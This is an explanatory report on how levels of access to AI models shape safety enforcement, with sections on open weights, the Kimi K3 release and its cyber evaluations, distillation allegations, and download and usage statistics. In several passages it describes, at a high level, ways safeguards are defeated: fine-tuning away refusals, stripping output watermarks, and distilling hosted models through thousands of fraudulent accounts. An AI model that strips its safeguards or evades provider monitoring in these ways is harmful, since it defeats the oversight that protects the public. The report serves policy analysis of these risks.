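# How broad access to AI affects safety enforcement and the monitoring of its uses

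## Levels of access and what enforcement requires

Access to an AI model can mean typing questions into a website or keeping a complete copy of the model on a home computer. When somebody uses a model to write fraudulent messages or plan a cyberattack, the kind of access they have largely determines who can detect it and who can stop it. Safety enforcement means finding and stopping such harmful uses. The companies that develop, distribute and run models each do part of this work, and governments act on all of them through law.

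### Weights, copies and derivatives

An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces the kind of output its developer wants, and the weights then determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model and change it.

Users reach a hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, over the internet, while the weights stay on computers that the provider controls. The provider is the company that serves the model, which may not be the company that trained it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually from a model repository (a website where developers publish models, such as Hugging Face). Meta's Llama models and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are open-weight. People often call such models open source, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report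 2026*, a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, prefer "open-weight" for most of them because the developers withhold the training data and code. Without these, outsiders can run and alter the model but can't rebuild it from scratch.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset to change what it does. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts, while somebody else might fine-tune the same model on examples of it agreeing to harmful requests. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which typically requires a data-centre machine, but only 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, which a very good desktop computer can typically hold. A derivative is a model made from another model's weights, whether by fine-tuning,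 quantisation, merging two models or attaching an add-on, and it can have derivatives of its own.

Publishing a model's weights has three consequences, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA. Other people can customise the model in ways the developer didn't plan. The developer can no longer control users or see what they do. Users can run the model on their own computers without sending their data to anyone, which matters to a hospital or a bank but also makes misuse harder to monitor.

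### Five levels of access

A chat product gives users the least access, since they can do little except type messages and read replies. The provider writes the software around the model, receives every message and usually holds an email address or a payment record for the account.

A programming interface, or API, lets other software send requests to the model, so another company can build it into a tutoring app or a customer-service line. The provider receives the requests but has a contract only with that company, and may not know who the company's customers are. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, concedes that even providers who monitor their interfaces have a limited view of downstream use, meaning what people other than the developer do with a model.

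Some providers also sell fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training, and the altered weights stay on the provider's computers. This can weaken a model's safeguards (trained refusals, input and output filters, and account bans) much as fine-tuning a downloaded model can, but here the provider can inspect the examples and delete the altered model.

At the next level, a third party hosts an open-weight model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, give Together and Amazon Bedrock as examples. To the user, this may feel exactly like a closed model's programming interface, but the developer no longer receives the requests. The host knows which model it is running, so it can cooperate with the developer on monitoring if they both choose to. A customer who rents computers from a cloud company and installs the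 weights themselves is harder to oversee, because the cloud company knows who is paying but not necessarily what the computers are doing.

At the last level of access, users run the weights on their own machines. The largest models still need far more computing power than a household has, though quantisation and smaller models keep reducing the hardware required. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models locally, documents their reasons. Members wanted control over their data and a model that does not change unless they change it. Some also saw the freedom to undo safety training as a benefit, because they rejected a company's right to decide what they may ask.

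*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers let people use a model, preferably through the cloud, without giving them what they would need to modify or reproduce it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Both papers focus on what the developer releases. Enforcement depends just as much on whose computer runs the model, because it is far easier to police use of the same model at a cloud company than on a laptop.

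Developers can make a model more open over time, but they cannot reverse this. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI opened its GLM-5.3 model in steps. Vetted security partners tested it first, then the company widened access and offered a programming interface, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Such plans can fail if the weights leak, as Solaiman records happened to the image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after Stability AI began hosting it in 2022.

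### Observe, identify, intervene, withdraw

Enforcement draws on four powers: observing a use, identifying who is responsible for it, intervening to stop it, and withdrawing the model altogether. Intervening can mean refusing a request, filtering an answer, or slowing down or closing an account.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists seven controls available to a developer that hosts its own model: monitoring usage, limiting its rate, detecting anomalies, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all seven for that copy. Anthropic used several of these controls in 2026 when it found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned the accounts, reported them and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according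 to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

A provider that can withdraw access to a model may still be unable to identify which users to cut off. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for every customer in the world, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The shutdown took effect within hours and was reversible. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the government lifted the restrictions at the end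 of the month and that Anthropic said it would restore access from 1 July.

The table shows who holds each power at each level.

| Level of access | Observe | Identify | Intervene | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Provider | Provider, as far as its account records go | Provider | Provider, for all users |
| Programming interface | Provider sees requests; the app's builder sees its own customers | Provider knows the builder; the builder knows its customers | Provider can cut off the app; the builder can cut off one customer | Provider, for all apps |
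| Fine-tuning through the provider | Provider, including the training examples | Provider, as far as its account records go | Provider, which can also reject the examples or delete the derivative | Provider, for the original and its derivatives |
| Open-weight model served by a third party | Host; the developer only if the host shares what it sees | Host, as far as its account records go | Host | Host, from its own service only |
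| Weights on one's own machine | The user alone | Nobody by default; a repository may know who downloaded the file | The user alone; others can act only on the effects | Nobody; a repository can stop new downloads |

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and found that commercial providers already run the underlying technology for fifteen of them. This assessment of readiness assumes that the company cooperates and the user has low to medium ability. Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a state that serves the model itself.

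The bottom row has some minor exceptions. Developers of open-weight models often ask for contact details and agreement to an acceptable use policy, a written list of forbidden uses, before a download. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on AI-made sexual abuse imagery, notes that these steps can record who obtained a model but cannot enforce anything afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* judges that removing a model from a repository still slows its spread, even though existing copies remain. Sometimes there is no repository that could remove the model. NTIA notes that the French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

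### One fraud campaign at two levels

In an invented case, a small gang wants to send text messages in six languages that appear to come from a parcel company. Each message asks for a customs fee and a card number.

Suppose the gang first buys access to a hosted model's programming interface with a stolen card. The provider receives thousands of requests for slightly different delivery notices, all with a payment link. An honest courier firm might send something similar, so the pattern alone is weak evidence, but the provider can also check the account's age, payment details and other requests. It does not learn the gang's names, but the account ties the requests together, and police can ask for its records. Without withdrawing the model, the provider can close the account, search for others that behave the same way and adjust its filters for every customer at once. The gang can open a new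 account or try another provider, but each attempt gives someone another chance to detect it.

Now suppose the gang downloads a quantised derivative whose refusals somebody has already removed, and runs it on a gaming computer. The repository records the download, but the developer sees no requests and has no account to close. The first outsiders to encounter the campaign are the people who receive the messages, followed by phone networks and banks. These companies can block numbers and freeze accounts, and detectives may find the gang by following the money, but they probably cannot tell which model wrote the messages. A hosted provider can build a hidden marker into its model's output, but Tse and colleagues explain that a person running weights locally can leave such markers out or strip them away. The derivative also remains available to other gangs even if the police arrest this one.

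To get this privacy, the gang needs hardware and some skill, and it gives up the strongest hosted models, which are months ahead of the best open-weight models. That loss matters little for parcel fraud, which does not need a leading model.

### What the International AI Safety Report says about open weights

Bengio and colleagues consider the benefits of open weights substantial. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and published weights let people who cannot afford that study the model and build on it. They can adapt it to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes, and keep sensitive data on their own devices. More outsiders can look for flaws, though they may not find them. For models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may outweigh the added risk of release, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

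The ability to modify a model also creates the danger. Users can fine-tune an open-weight model for a harmful purpose or undo its safety training far more easily than they can with a closed model. Many users have neither the skill nor the motive to do this, but Bengio and colleagues are concerned about the highly motivated few, who may also use open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

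Release is also irreversible. A repository can remove a model, which hinders casual offenders, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. Flaws are hard to fix for the same reason. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for everyone, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it. The report makes no policy recommendations. It describes one way to judge a release, by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible, and warns that small additions can accumulate over successive releases.

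### Diversification and fragmentation

Wider access can lead to diversification, where people put models to more kinds of use, and to fragmentation, where standards and responsibility for those uses split among many actors. The two are easily confused, but either can occur alone. Ten thousand different apps built on one hosted model are diverse, yet the provider can still set a common rule for them and cut them all off. If ten companies serve the same open-weight model as a plain chatbot, they add hardly any new uses, but each company has its own rules and abuse team, the teams vary in quality, and a user banned by one company can try another.

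NTIA credits open weights with diversifying the actors who take part in AI research and development, though a wider range of people need not produce a wider range of uses. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights let others make decisions about acceptable behaviour that a closed developer would make alone, and that a world of customised models may be less exposed to one shared flaw. But Tse and colleagues argue that if a large share of applications are built on a few open models, a flaw in one of those models spreads to everything built on it, and no one can repair all the copies.

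Fragmentation is the main problem for enforcement. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found in *Beyond the Binary* no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should publish an advanced model's weights, so one company can release a model after minimal evaluation that another would consider too dangerous to publish. Responsibility for modified models is also unsettled. Bengio and colleagues offer no settled answer on who should be accountable for a modified model if one person removes its safeguards, a second hosts it and a third uses it to commit fraud.

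## How capabilities spread from a few developers to many users

An ability that only one company's model has today can reach other users in four ways. Another developer can publish the weights of a model with the same ability. Training can become cheaper, so more organisations can afford to build such a model, and running it can become cheaper, so more people can use a copy. A developer can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers so that it acquires some of that model's abilities.

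Publishing weights puts copies beyond any provider's control, while cheaper training adds developers who each set their own rules. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, often draws on a hosted model, so the provider has a chance to notice it. In practice these routes combine, because a company can distil a rival's model to train its own at lower cost and then publish the weights.

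### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on Hugging Face on 27 July, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, or parameters.

On many general tests, K3 came close to the best closed models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists a score of 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 88.0% for Fable 5 and 88.8% for Sol. K3 trailed Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, scoring 43.5% without tools against 53.3%. K3 beat both models on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, but Fable 5's safeguards rerouted 35% of those tasks to an older model, which may have lowered its score.

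Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 also beat both models in website-building tests by the evaluator Arena. But Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), acknowledges that K3 trails Fable 5 and Sol overall, with a noticeable gap in user experience.

K3 did much worse at hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it together (CAISI, 2026). In one test, the models had to build working attacks using 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 never built an attack that would let an attacker run any program on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models.

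K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. CAISI and AISI concluded that it can attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself once somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so a well-defended company would be harder to attack. The evaluators also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than the evaluators did.

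### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a time lag. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when its weights became public. Kimi K3's lag was 95 days. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days simply because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

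Epoch AI, a research organisation, avoids this dependence on the date by averaging over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it identified the best open-weight model and the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Under a stricter statistical rule, which requires the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average is six months.

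Others have used different tests. Mozilla, which promotes open technology, compared the length of tasks models can complete in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). CAISI evaluated one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a suite of benchmarks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover only hacking ability.

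| Source and date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon Ergo (the leading US open-weight model) | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model on each day | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
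| CAISI, tested April 2026 | A suite of benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because of the type of task. AISI found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking exercises but nearly seven months behind on long attacks against simulated networks. It treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than exercises. The lag on hacking has still narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025.

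Public tests probably understate how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more for public tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, rebuilt its main index in November 2026 so that developers cannot train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

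The calculations also leave out closed models that companies do not release publicly. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, because it could build complete cyberattacks without human help. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.3 also had strong cyberattack abilities. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but Barry's independent estimate of six to seven months is not far from this five-month gap.

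AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models, before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A few months is enough to find such flaws, but organisations also have to fix them and install the fixes.

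Even if open models stay three or four months behind the leading models, they matter more to honest users and criminals alike once they are good enough for the job. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, which Raschka puts 130 days behind at its release in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding jobs people pay Anthropic for.

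### Cheaper training

Even if nobody published weights, falling costs would let more developers train models of a given ability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models this with a graph of performance against investment in computing. When training becomes more efficient, reaching a given performance takes less money, so more actors can afford it. The paper calls this the access effect. Every developer can also get more performance from the same budget, which the paper calls the performance effect.

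Their illustration has three actors with large, moderate and small budgets. The actor with the large budget is the first to reach some ability, Capability X. As efficiency improves, the actor with the moderate budget reaches it too. The actor with the small budget reaches it last, when the other two can already train models well beyond X. Abilities therefore spread, but the biggest spender still tends to discover new ones first.

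The speed of this process is uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results for 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, *C*. They related it to the amount of computation used in training, *F*, by the equation

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *k* measures how much capability extra computation buys and *b* measures the quality of the training methods. From three generations of Meta's Llama models they estimated *k* at 0.168. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

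Suppose a leading developer spends $1 billion on the computing for one training run and a smaller company can afford $10 million. If the cost of matching the original model falls sixfold a year, it drops to about $167 million after one year and $28 million after two. The time needed to close the 100-fold gap is

log 100 / log 6 ≈ 2.6 years.

The smaller company has then caught up with the leader's old model and can do things that only the leader could do before. If the leader still spends $1 billion, its budget is still 100 times larger, and it can now train a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start.

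The answer depends heavily on the sixfold rate. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year, largely because the Llama generations give different values of *k*. At the fiftyfold rate, the gap closes in 1.2 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold a year, at which the gap would take 4.2 years to close. It also estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with the sixfold rate, that would close the gap in 2.2 years. None of these figures covers salaries, data or failed experiments, so the total cost of developing a model may fall more slowly.

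Efficiency alone does not seem to explain why the lag is only a few months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computation to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. The two models' scores on Epoch AI's index differ by less than two points. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, an elevenfold gap should take about 1.4 years to close, but K2.5 followed GPT-5 by less than six months. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, and training methods may be improving faster than sixfold a year. Tuning for public tests and distillation could also account for part of the difference.

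Oversight that finds developers by the size of their computing clusters becomes less effective as training requires less computing power. A dangerous capability that once required one of the largest clusters will later require only a smaller one, which a government monitoring only the largest would miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the amount of computing power monitored must either grow over time or be large from the start.

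### Cheaper running and the hardware that K3 needs

After a developer has trained a model, each use still costs money for computing. AISI compared the cost of running its tests on different models at the developers' advertised prices. One long attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did not. On simpler tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both solved every time, the cost was $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. With the lower-priced models, people can afford many more attempts, whether to test their own company's defences or to attack somebody else's.

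Quantisation can also cut hardware costs, but Moonshot applied it to K3 before release. The company trained the model to work with 4-bit weights and published them in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, so users cannot get the usual saving by converting the model from 16 bits to 4.

Even at 4 bits, K3 is far too large for a normal home computer. Each weight takes half a byte, so 2.8 trillion of them fill 1.4 terabytes. A common data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill about 18 chips. The files are slightly larger than this because MXFP4 also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights, and the chips need memory for the text they are processing. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for running K3 efficiently.

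K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights to produce each token (a word or part of a word). This reduces the calculation but does little to reduce the memory needed, since the next token may use different weights. An enthusiast could keep the weights on a disk and read in only those needed for each token. At 4 bits per weight, that is 52 gigabytes per token, which a fast home drive would take roughly seven seconds to read, so a single paragraph could take many minutes.

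Most individuals who want to use K3 must therefore go through Moonshot or another host, so a company can still monitor their use even though the weights are public. A business or government agency with its own data centre can run K3 privately, and so can a customer who rents enough chips.

Smaller models later bring similar abilities to home computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. If that pattern has continued, a powerful home computer in December 2026 can run a model comparable to the leading hosted models of late 2025. K3's size therefore offers little protection against the misuse of abilities that were already dangerous by then.

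### Distillation and the allegation against Alibaba

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions or tasks, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need the first model's weights. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The practice is disputed when a company distils a competitor's hosted model against the competitor's terms of service.

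In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. On 10 June Anthropic made a further allegation in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and ranking member of the US Senate Banking Committee. According to Euronext (2026), the letter alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen AI lab had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* adds that the exchanges targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, the ability to plan and carry out tasks with many steps.

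Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, Euronext reported. The figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping the practice and was asking for tighter export controls. They count the answers the operators collected and do not measure how much Alibaba's models improved as a result.

Over 44 days, 28.8 million exchanges spread across 25,000 accounts come to about 26 per account per day. A programmer who works with Claude all day could easily send that many. A simple limit on each account's volume that was low enough to catch the average account in this campaign would therefore also block many honest customers. Some accounts may have been much busier than average and easier to catch.

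The total of roughly 650,000 exchanges a day looks far more suspicious, but a provider can see it as one campaign only if it connects the accounts. Shared payment details or similar patterns of requests might reveal the connection, as with the parcel-fraud gang. Anthropic connected the accounts, but the operators still obtained millions of answers.

Distillation might help explain why K3 did well on general tests but poorly at building cyberattacks. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and suggests that K3's cyber results support the accusation. This is plausible because a hosted model that refuses to build attacks gives a distiller few examples to learn from. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking than into programming and office work, and the test results are consistent with both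 explanations.

US export law offers little help against distillation. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told Fortune (2026) in June that querying a model through a programming interface does not count as exporting it. He pointed to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill then in committee, as one way Congress could tighten the rules.

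## Whether wider access produces a wider range of uses

Since 2022, many more people have begun to publish and adapt AI models, and the models people download perform a wider range of tasks. It is less certain that people use models for more purposes. The largest study of requests to open-weight models found that roleplay and programming made up most of the text the models processed, and people also use hosted models for both. No study has separated the effect of wider access from that of better and cheaper models.

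### Who makes the models that people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examines Hugging Face's weekly download counts from June 2020 to August 2025. Several of the researchers work for Hugging Face, and the team had access to its internal logs.

Many downloads come from software rather than from people choosing a model. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically fetches a small old model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test a change. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models on the site, which accounted for 97.6% of downloads, or about 2.2 billion. For most comparisons over time, they also ignored downloads of any model more than a year old, because automatic downloads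 accumulate on old models. This filter also excludes people who are content with an old model.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together received between 40% and 60% of downloads. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, and thousands of people began to make modified versions of it and add-ons, often to imitate a particular artistic style. The share of downloads going to developers outside the 20 most popular rose from 20% to more than half. Companies' share fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of individuals with no listed organisation rose from 17% to 39%.

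Chinese companies' share of downloads grew later. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese models received 17.1% of downloads and American models 15.8%. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together accounted for 14%.

Hugging Face (2026) put China's share at 41% in its spring report on open models, without explaining the basis of the figure. That may be compatible with the 17.1% reported by Longpre and colleagues. They did not assign a country to 57.6% of the recent downloads, because the models came from unaffiliated individuals or international groups, and 17.1% is about 40% of the remainder.

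Longpre and colleagues also describe a new layer of intermediaries, which rarely train models from scratch. They take someone else's published model and quantise it or convert it to a format that suits a particular program or type of computer. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received more than 22% of recent downloads. Intermediaries make it much easier to run a large model on a laptop, so more people can use it. But those people may use it for the same things as customers of hosted chatbots, so the popularity of intermediaries is weak evidence of new uses.

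Fewer models now come with their training data. Models whose developers disclosed the data and made it available received 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 but 39% in 2025. People can still fine-tune a model without having its original training data, so this change doesn't necessarily reduce the range of uses. But without that data, it is harder to judge in advance whether a model suits an unusual purpose, such as sorting medical notes in Swahili.

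### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is a common measure of how far a few competitors dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of their market shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Suppose three developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of downloads. The index is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. With ten developers at 10% each, it is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10, and with a single developer it is 1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally popular developers that would produce the same index, so 0.38 is equivalent to about 2.6 equally popular developers.

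In 2021 the index was about 0.3 for developers and 0.6 for countries. Longpre and colleagues list these values in the opposite order, but 0.3 is too low for countries because the United States had more than 60% of the market, which alone contributes at least 0.36. Concentration then fell steeply, especially in early 2024. It began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen grew.

An index of developers is poor evidence of how people use models, but the types of model they download are somewhat better evidence. Longpre and colleagues used trained annotators to classify 2,875 popular models, with the following results.

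| Type of model | Share of downloads up to 2022 | Share of downloads in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying and searching text | 75.2% | 22.9% |
| Generating text | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| Generating images | Under 1% | 23.0% |
| Audio | 1.0% | 9.2% |
| Classifying and searching images | 0.2% | 6.6% |
| Generating several media | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Generating video | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Other | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Undocumented | 1.9% | 10.6% |

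When the index is calculated for these types instead of for developers, it falls over time from about 0.61 to 0.17. That is like going from fewer than two equally popular types to about six. Most of the fall had happened by 2023, when the index was near 0.20.

This is the best statistical evidence for diversification, though it is indirect. A model that generates images has different uses from one that files documents, so the range of uses among people who download models must have grown. But the categories are very broad. A text-generating model can write a wedding speech, a computer program or a phishing message, and the table would not show a change in the balance between these.

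### What people ask the models to do

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examines what people do with models, using records from OpenRouter, a company that passes its customers' requests to more than 300 models from over 60 providers. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Their data cover more than 100 trillion tokens, and most of the analysis concerns the year to November 2025.

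The researchers did not read the requests themselves. OpenRouter ran an automatic classifier on about 0.25% of prompts and answers, from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The classifier used up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt to assign topics such as programming or role-playing games. These labels begin in May 2025. The study has no category for fraud or other misuse, and people with something to hide have good reason to refuse to share their data, so it is little help in estimating how many uses are harmful.

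Open-weight models processed about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Roleplay, which includes interactive stories, games and conversations with fictional characters, made up about 52% of their use, and programming another 15–20%. Translation, general questions and education had much smaller shares. Across all models, nearly 60% of roleplay tokens were for role-playing games and about 15% were adult content.

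The mix varies a great deal from one developer's models to another's.

| Developer or model family | Weights | Main uses on OpenRouter in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | Closed | Programming and technology, over 80% |
| xAI | Mostly closed | Programming, often over 80% until late November |
| OpenAI | Mostly closed | Programming 29%, technology 29%, science under 15% |
| Google | Mostly closed | A wide mix including translation, science and law; programming about 18% |
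| DeepSeek | Open | Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment, often over two thirds |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Mostly open | Programming, 40–60% |

DeepSeek and Qwen both publish their models' weights, but Qwen's mix of uses looks more like Claude's than like DeepSeek's. Google, whose leading models are closed, has the widest mix in the table. Price, quality and reputation probably influence these differences more than openness does.

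Roleplay also existed on closed models before it shifted toward open ones. In May 2025 closed models handled about 70% of roleplay tokens on OpenRouter. By late 2025 they handled 42%, about the same as open-weight models from outside China. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that users prefer open-weight models for roleplay partly because these models often have weaker content filters. If they are right, wider access gave people another place to pursue an existing use, with looser rules, rather than creating a new one.

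This still changes enforcement. For example, a provider that bans sexual roleplay involving real people may see such requests disappear from its service, which would look like success to the provider even if the requests continued at a host with no such ban.

Measuring use in tokens also distorts comparisons between uses. Programming requests often include more than 20,000 tokens of existing code, so one can count as much as 50 general questions of 400 tokens each. Programming rose from about 11% of all OpenRouter tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year, but its share of requests may have risen much less. Counting people would give a different result again, because one company running an automated programming tool can use more tokens than thousands of people who each ask a few questions a week.

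### Whether OpenRouter's customers are typical

Aubakirova and colleagues consider OpenRouter broadly representative because it is large and has customers worldwide. Longpre and colleagues decided against relying on it, arguing that its choice of models and its customer base are limited, and that its figures favour models that people cannot easily reach through another programming interface.

Longpre and colleagues' objection is serious for any comparison between open and closed models. People who want Claude or ChatGPT can go directly to Anthropic or OpenAI, and most ordinary users probably do. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately developers, so its records of Claude and GPT models are a poor guide to what people do in those companies' own apps. Aubakirova and colleagues themselves note that a fair amount of early ChatGPT use was casual and creative. The contrast between playful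 uses of open models and work-related uses of closed ones may therefore partly reflect who uses OpenRouter. OpenRouter's records also omit privately run copies, which particularly affects the data on small models because people run those themselves most often.

Open-weight models' share of the service's tokens has since grown, passing half by mid-2026, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), a Japanese article on Mozilla's report about open models. In June the five models with the most traffic were all open-weight. DeepSeek V4 Flash came first with 18.4 trillion tokens, twice as many as the leading closed model, Claude Opus 4.7. These totals are not broken down by task, so it is unclear whether roleplay has kept its share.

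The same Mozilla report also draws on a survey from outside OpenRouter, in which Mozilla and the research firm SlashData asked developers who were adding AI features to their software which models they used. @IT reports that half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones, and 21% used only closed ones. So much overlap would be surprising if the two kinds of model served quite separate purposes, though a developer may well use one for experiments and the other for a finished product.

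Some evidence points to such a division. Of the developers using open models, 51% had put them into production, meaning software that customers use, compared with 63% for closed models. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) says Mozilla attributes most of this gap to a lack of operating tools and trust, not to the models' abilities. Counts of projects therefore overstate the variety of working applications, somewhat more for open models.

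### New fields and small communities

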